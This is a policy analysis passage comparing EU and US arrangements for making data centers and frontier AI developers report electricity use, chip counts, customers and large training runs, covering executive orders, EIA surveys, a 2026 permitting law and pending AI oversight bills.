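The easiest change would be to require developers to state where they trained a model in the technical documentation they keep under the AI Act. The AI Office could then look up the site in the register and check whether it had used enough electricity to train the model. The Commission could probably add this requirement through its power to amend Annex XI. The check would work only for models that developers had declared, and only if they named the right site.

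Finding an undeclared run would require changes to the register.

| Change | Likely legal route | What an official could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Report the number and type of AI chips | Amend the delegated regulation | How much the site can compute |
| Name any customer using more than, say, 10 megawatts | Cloud and AI Development Act | Which developer to question |
| Let the AI Office use individual entries | A clause in either law | Whether a site and a developer's file agree |

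Chip counts would fit most easily into energy law. Officials can't judge how efficiently a data center computes without knowing what hardware it uses, and the March draft already included a plan to consider indicators for computing equipment at the first review. Customer names have little to do with efficiency, so they would fit better in a law on cloud computing.

The last change may be partly unnecessary, because the AI Office belongs to the Commission and the regulation gives the Commission access to every entry. But the regulation's preamble describes the data as a basis for planning and for assessing sustainability, and the only other use it expressly allows is using aggregated data for statistics. A sentence permitting the AI Office to consult individual entries would settle the question.

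With all of these changes, an official could learn that a named developer had 40,000 B200s at the site. That still wouldn't show what the chips were doing, but the official would know whom to ask. Quarterly reports would let them ask while a long training run was still under way.

### Trade secrets, security and a new purpose

Companies would object that rivals could use chip counts and customer names to work out their plans. The existing confidentiality clause would address much of this objection, because only officials would see the new figures. But the environmental and catastrophic risk agendas diverge on this clause. Environmental campaigners want it removed so that residents can see a site's water and energy use. Someone overseeing frontier models may prefer to keep it, since companies would fight harder against reporting chip counts if anyone could request them.

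A law could satisfy both by making each site's energy and water use public and keeping its chips and customers secret. Irion's case-by-case approach would allow this. Companies might still object, because analysts could use the published energy figures to estimate how many chips a site has.

The security objection is stronger. The register already records how much backup each site has for its power and cooling. If it also listed chips and customers, a saboteur could use it to find the most valuable AI hardware and judge how easily it might fail. The Commission could store the new fields separately and give only a few officials access, but leaking them would do more harm than leaking water figures.

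Operators could also complain that they supplied the data for one purpose and officials are using it for another. The Commission already plans to reuse the register for energy statistics and sustainable finance rules, but both are closer to the original purpose than checking on frontier models. Even fewer operators might then report, which would leave energy officials with less data than they have now. Governments could reduce that risk by enforcing the existing reporting duty before adding to it, since a field for AI chips is of little use if the sites that contain them don't report.

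## US federal reporting: from notices of large training runs to energy surveys

An EU official would have to combine two sets of records to connect a frontier model with the building where a developer trained it. In 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report both large training runs and large computing clusters to a single department on national security grounds, but the order lasted less than 15 months. Most new federal reporting since then concerns electricity, and its supporters cite household bills and the grid.

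### Notices of training runs, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. The first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Developers had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and explain how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of safety tests, including any on whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself.

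The second kind of report covered hardware. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. Reaching that threshold takes about 100,000 H100 chips and 140 megawatts at the chip's maximum 16-bit speed, or about 20,000 B200s and 50 megawatts with 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40% of its maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. If a site was large enough, Commerce would therefore have been told its total computing power, which people in Memphis had to estimate from turbines.

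The Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a rule that would require regular reports (Federal Register, 2024).

1. Every quarter, a company would email the department if it was doing, or planned within six months to do, a training run above 10^26 operations, or if it was acquiring a cluster above the threshold.
2. The department would send questions about the training, the weights, the safety tests and anything else that bore on safety or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer.
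3. If the answers were unclear, the company would have seven days to explain them.

A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm this for seven more quarters. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds and that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year, which is more than 330 hours each even if all 15 had to report. The rule's list of topics didn't include electricity, water or emissions.

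The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president study whether American industry can supply the military. Commerce therefore had to present safety reports as a study of defense suppliers. It argued that the armed forces would depend on products containing AI models, so the government needed to know whether those models were reliable and secure. It also said the answers would help it decide whether to stimulate development of more models. The act allows subpoenas and inspections of a company's premises. Commerce would have kept companies' answers confidential.

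Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. The rule still wasn't final in November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could demand the same reports again as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

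### Federal land in exchange for clean power and model testing

Six days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which joined the energy and safety agendas. It offered developers federal land with quick permits. The Defense and Energy departments would each look for at least three sites suitable for a frontier data center. Companies would compete for leases, with the aim of starting construction by January 2026 and running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

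In return, a company would accept conditions in its lease or contract. On the energy side, it had to:

- obtain enough new clean generation to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour, from plants that could actually deliver power to the site
- pay all the costs of power lines, environmental reviews and eventual decommissioning, along with a market rent

The order counted nuclear power as clean, and also gas plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

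On the security side, the company had to:

- follow federal standards for protecting model weights, hardware and buildings
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a body within Commerce, to cooperate on evaluating any model developed, run or stored at the site
- take part in regular assessments of what those models meant for national security

Applicants also had to describe the frontier training they planned at the site, in the same proposal that set out its construction and financing. Officials would judge that proposal partly on energy and water efficiency. They would have seen the location, power supply and intended use together, a combination missing from New York's laws and from the EU's two sets of records. The order also touched on part of the fairness agenda by favoring sites where the cancer risk from air pollution was no higher than the national average.

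The bargain applied only to companies that wanted federal land, so a developer who disliked the conditions could build on private land instead. The agreement with the AI Safety Institute provided for joint evaluations, but the order didn't require models to pass them. The two departments could also leave out a condition if they judged that it didn't serve national defense, national security or the public interest.

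Trump left this order in place for six months, perhaps because its main purpose was to get data centers built. On July 23, 2025, he replaced it with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which dropped both the clean power condition and the model evaluations. According to a summary with the same title by the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation (2025), the new order offers loans, grants and tax incentives to projects that, for example, cost more than $500 million or draw more than 100 megawatts, so size had become a reason for the government to help a project.

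### Counting what data centers use

The federal government doesn't measure how much electricity the country's data centers use. The usual figure is 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of US consumption. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) takes this figure from a report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

In February 2024 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, an early attempt to fill the gap. The bill would have directed the Environmental Protection Agency to study AI's effects on the environment and federal standards officials to set up a system for companies to report those effects. Reporting would have been voluntary, but Congress still didn't pass the bill before the session ended.

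The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, has made more progress. On March 25, 2026, the EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data center.

The same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked the EIA in a letter for a mandatory annual survey. They argued in the letter, published by Warren's office, that the agency already has a legal duty to provide authoritative data on energy demand. In his April 9 reply (EIA, 2026), administrator Tristan Abbey said the pilots were a necessary step toward a mandatory national survey. He also promised to run a second round in at least three more states and to complete both rounds by September 30.

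Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) presented the agency's plan as a commitment won from the agency, but complained that the pilots covered only a fraction of the country's data centers. The senators probably deserve some credit for getting the plan in writing. They can't have prompted the pilots, because the agency announced them on the day the senators wrote.

According to Abbey's letter, the pilot questions cover:

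- yearly electricity consumption and any generation on site
- the type of data center, its age and its floor area
- servers and cooling systems
- power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment

The question about on-site generation could have revealed xAI's turbines in Memphis if the agency had asked it there and the company had answered. The server questions might reveal AI chips, depending on their wording. Nothing on the list concerns training or the customers who rent the machines.

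On November 27 the agency proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover every data center with at least one megawatt of computing capacity, and that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking just under nine hours. The first survey would run in 2027 and collect data for 2026. The notice doesn't include the questions or specify whether companies would have to answer, despite what Abbey told Warren. The public can comment until January 26, 2027. The agency had published no results from the pilots by the end of November.

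People who work on AI policy more broadly also support compulsory energy reporting. *Information is Power* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress to require standardized reports to the EIA. The group also campaigns for rules on advanced AI, but its argument here is almost entirely about the grid. It argues that grid operators who don't know how much electricity data centers will use must plan cautiously, which raises costs for everyone. It adds that published estimates of the energy a language model uses to answer one request range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

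### A reporting duty in a permitting law

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act will require utilities to report separately how much electricity they sell to data centers, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). The law's main purpose is to speed up permits for power lines and other energy projects, but it also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their power and the grid upgrades they need. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 in November. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, according to *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026), and Trump signed it two days later.

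Martin Heinrich, a Democrat who had also backed Markey's bill, was one of the law's four original sponsors. Hawley, who had wanted mandatory reporting, was one of two Republican senators to vote against it. Some environmental advocates also opposed it because they feared that faster permits would accelerate the data center boom, according to *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight* (Lavelle, 2026). The law advanced energy reporting, but it may also increase the energy use being reported.

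Developers can't easily understate the new figures, as they could in a self-reported survey, because the figures come from the utilities that meter and bill for the electricity. The utilities will report through an existing form, EIA-861, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That form covers each utility's total sales, not sales to individual customers. A small rural utility with one enormous data center would in effect be reporting that site's consumption, but in Northern Virginia the figure would combine dozens of sites. The figures would also omit power that a company generates for itself.

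A second bill may narrow the cost rules almost immediately. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Senate has approved an exemption from paying for grid upgrades for data centers that mainly provide internet access or communications. The environmental law group Earthjustice thinks the wording might cover services such as ChatGPT and Claude. The House could vote on the exemption as soon as December 8. Although it concerns payments, it shows how much can depend on how a law defines a data center.

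A register of large electricity users may be more useful for finding AI sites than either the survey or the sales figures. In July PJM, which runs the grid across all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, proposed a register whose listed users could lose power during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). Federal regulators have since approved a requirement for utilities to report customers that use 50 megawatts or more, according to 商傳媒. PJM's territory includes Pennsylvania and most of Virginia, and developers have proposed a total of 57 gigawatts of data centers in the two states, according to figures Gibbs cites.

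By coincidence, 50 megawatts is about what a cluster of Nvidia B200 chips needs to reach the 10^20 operations per second specified in Biden's 2023 order. A grid register could therefore identify many of the sites that Commerce once sought reports on. It would also include steel mills and ordinary cloud data centers, so someone would have to separate those from the AI sites.

### Voluntary reviews and three new bills

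Trump's administration has meanwhile resumed security oversight on a voluntary basis. Executive Order 14409, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a process for developers to share their most advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says the period was up to 90 days in an earlier draft. The White House withdrew that draft in May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones. The final order kept the draft's classified review of models.

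*Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (Crowell & Moring) calls this a broader intervention than Biden's 2023 order. It goes further in one respect, since officials can examine the model itself instead of relying on the developer's test results. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that it does not require a license or clearance, and companies can decline to take part, which they could not do under Biden's order.

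The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary as well. Under it, six companies will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These steps might produce good records inside the companies, but none requires the companies to report compute or electricity use to the government.

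Three proposals in Congress would restore mandatory oversight. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December).

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up this system without binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
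- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

These powers concern models and the companies that make them, and a regulator could exercise them without knowing how much electricity a building uses. The regulator would still have to decide which models to examine, and training compute is the obvious first filter. Evaluators working inside a company could ask how much compute it used to train a model. Electricity data would be most useful for checking the answer or finding a developer that hadn't disclosed its compute.

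In May, Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) also published a bill on large electricity users such as data centers. The bill would amend the Federal Power Act, and it cites reliability, household rates and American technological leadership. Schiff put energy in a separate bill, as did the New York legislators who sponsored both a frontier law and a data center pause.

### The reporting arrangements side by side

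| Arrangement | Legal ground | What companies report | Who receives it | Verification | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 and Commerce rule | Defense Production Act | Training above 10^26 operations, cluster locations and power, safety tests | Commerce | Follow-up questions; the act allows inspections | Revoked January 2025; rule never final |
| Order 14141 | Leases of federal land | Planned training, energy plans, security measures | Defense and Energy departments | Lease terms, model evaluations | Revoked July 2025 |
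| EIA pilots | Voluntary statistics | Yearly electricity use, servers, cooling | EIA | Not stated | No published results |
| Form EIA-872 | Federal statistics laws | Energy use and site characteristics | EIA | Not stated | Proposed |
| Permitting law | Act of Congress | Electricity that utilities sell to data centers | EIA | Utilities' own meters | Enacted |
| Order 14409 | Voluntary | The model, up to 30 days before release | Federal government | Classified review | In force |

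### Whether energy is a sturdier reason

Judging by the last column, energy reporting looks more durable than safety reporting. The only remaining federal reporting requirement concerns electricity, while only state law requires safety reports from frontier developers.

But most of this difference may come from the kind of legal document. Biden used executive orders, which a successor can cancel alone, whereas Congress required the utility reports by statute and would have to vote again to remove them. Congress never voted on the notices of training runs, so nobody knows whether a law requiring them would have survived, though New York's and California's safety laws have lasted so far.

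Order 14141 is a better test because it held both rationales in one document. The clean power condition did not protect the model evaluations, and Trump removed both on the same day. Markey's bill, which relied openly on environmental harm, also failed. The versions that advanced were about prices and a reliable grid, which Warren and Hawley could agree on, as could the Republican majorities that passed the permitting law. The evidence favors defending a reporting duty with an argument about electricity bills rather than an environmental one.

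The EIA also has some protection because its data and analysis don't need approval from any other federal official. But Form EIA-872 still needs White House clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and this protection won't help if the White House refuses.

Energy reporting has survived partly because companies have to disclose so little. A company loses few secrets when a utility adds up its sales to data centers or an agency publishes a national total. The Commerce rule included questions about security weaknesses and dangerous capabilities, and gave officials a basis for further demands. If Congress added those questions to an energy survey, the survey would probably meet the same opposition. This evidence covers only about three years of policy under two presidents, so any ranking of the two rationales is tentative.

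### What the electricity figures leave out

Suppose a developer plans a training run above 10^26 operations that will start in February 2027 and finish in April. Under the Commerce rule, the company would have told the government about the run by October 15, 2026, and officials could have asked about its safeguards in the four months before training began. Under the proposed energy survey, the EIA would collect the site's total energy use for 2027 in 2028, about as late as the EU register would.

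The survey would also miss the smaller training runs on biological data that Biden's order covered. A site at the survey's one-megawatt minimum, using H100s, could reach the order's threshold of 10^23 operations for these runs in about four days, and a run that short would not be visible in a yearly total.

Most officials also wouldn't be allowed to see the answers, because the EIA plans to collect them under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which restricts such data to statistical purposes. An agency can't use one company's answers to regulate or investigate it. The EU register is less restrictive, since the Commission has access to each site's figures and also supervises frontier models. Even if Form EIA-872 asked for the exact number of AI chips, a safety regulator in Commerce couldn't use the replies to choose which company to question.

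Congress could avoid this by separately requiring owners of the largest data centers, such as those above 50 megawatts, to report their chips and main customers to the Commerce Department, which could check the reports against grid operators' registers. The moratorium bill's quarterly reports would be public, but they wouldn't have to cover chips or customers. Removing the confidentiality promise from the EIA's survey would be riskier, because companies might answer less fully. EU operators might do the same if the EU register were given a new purpose.
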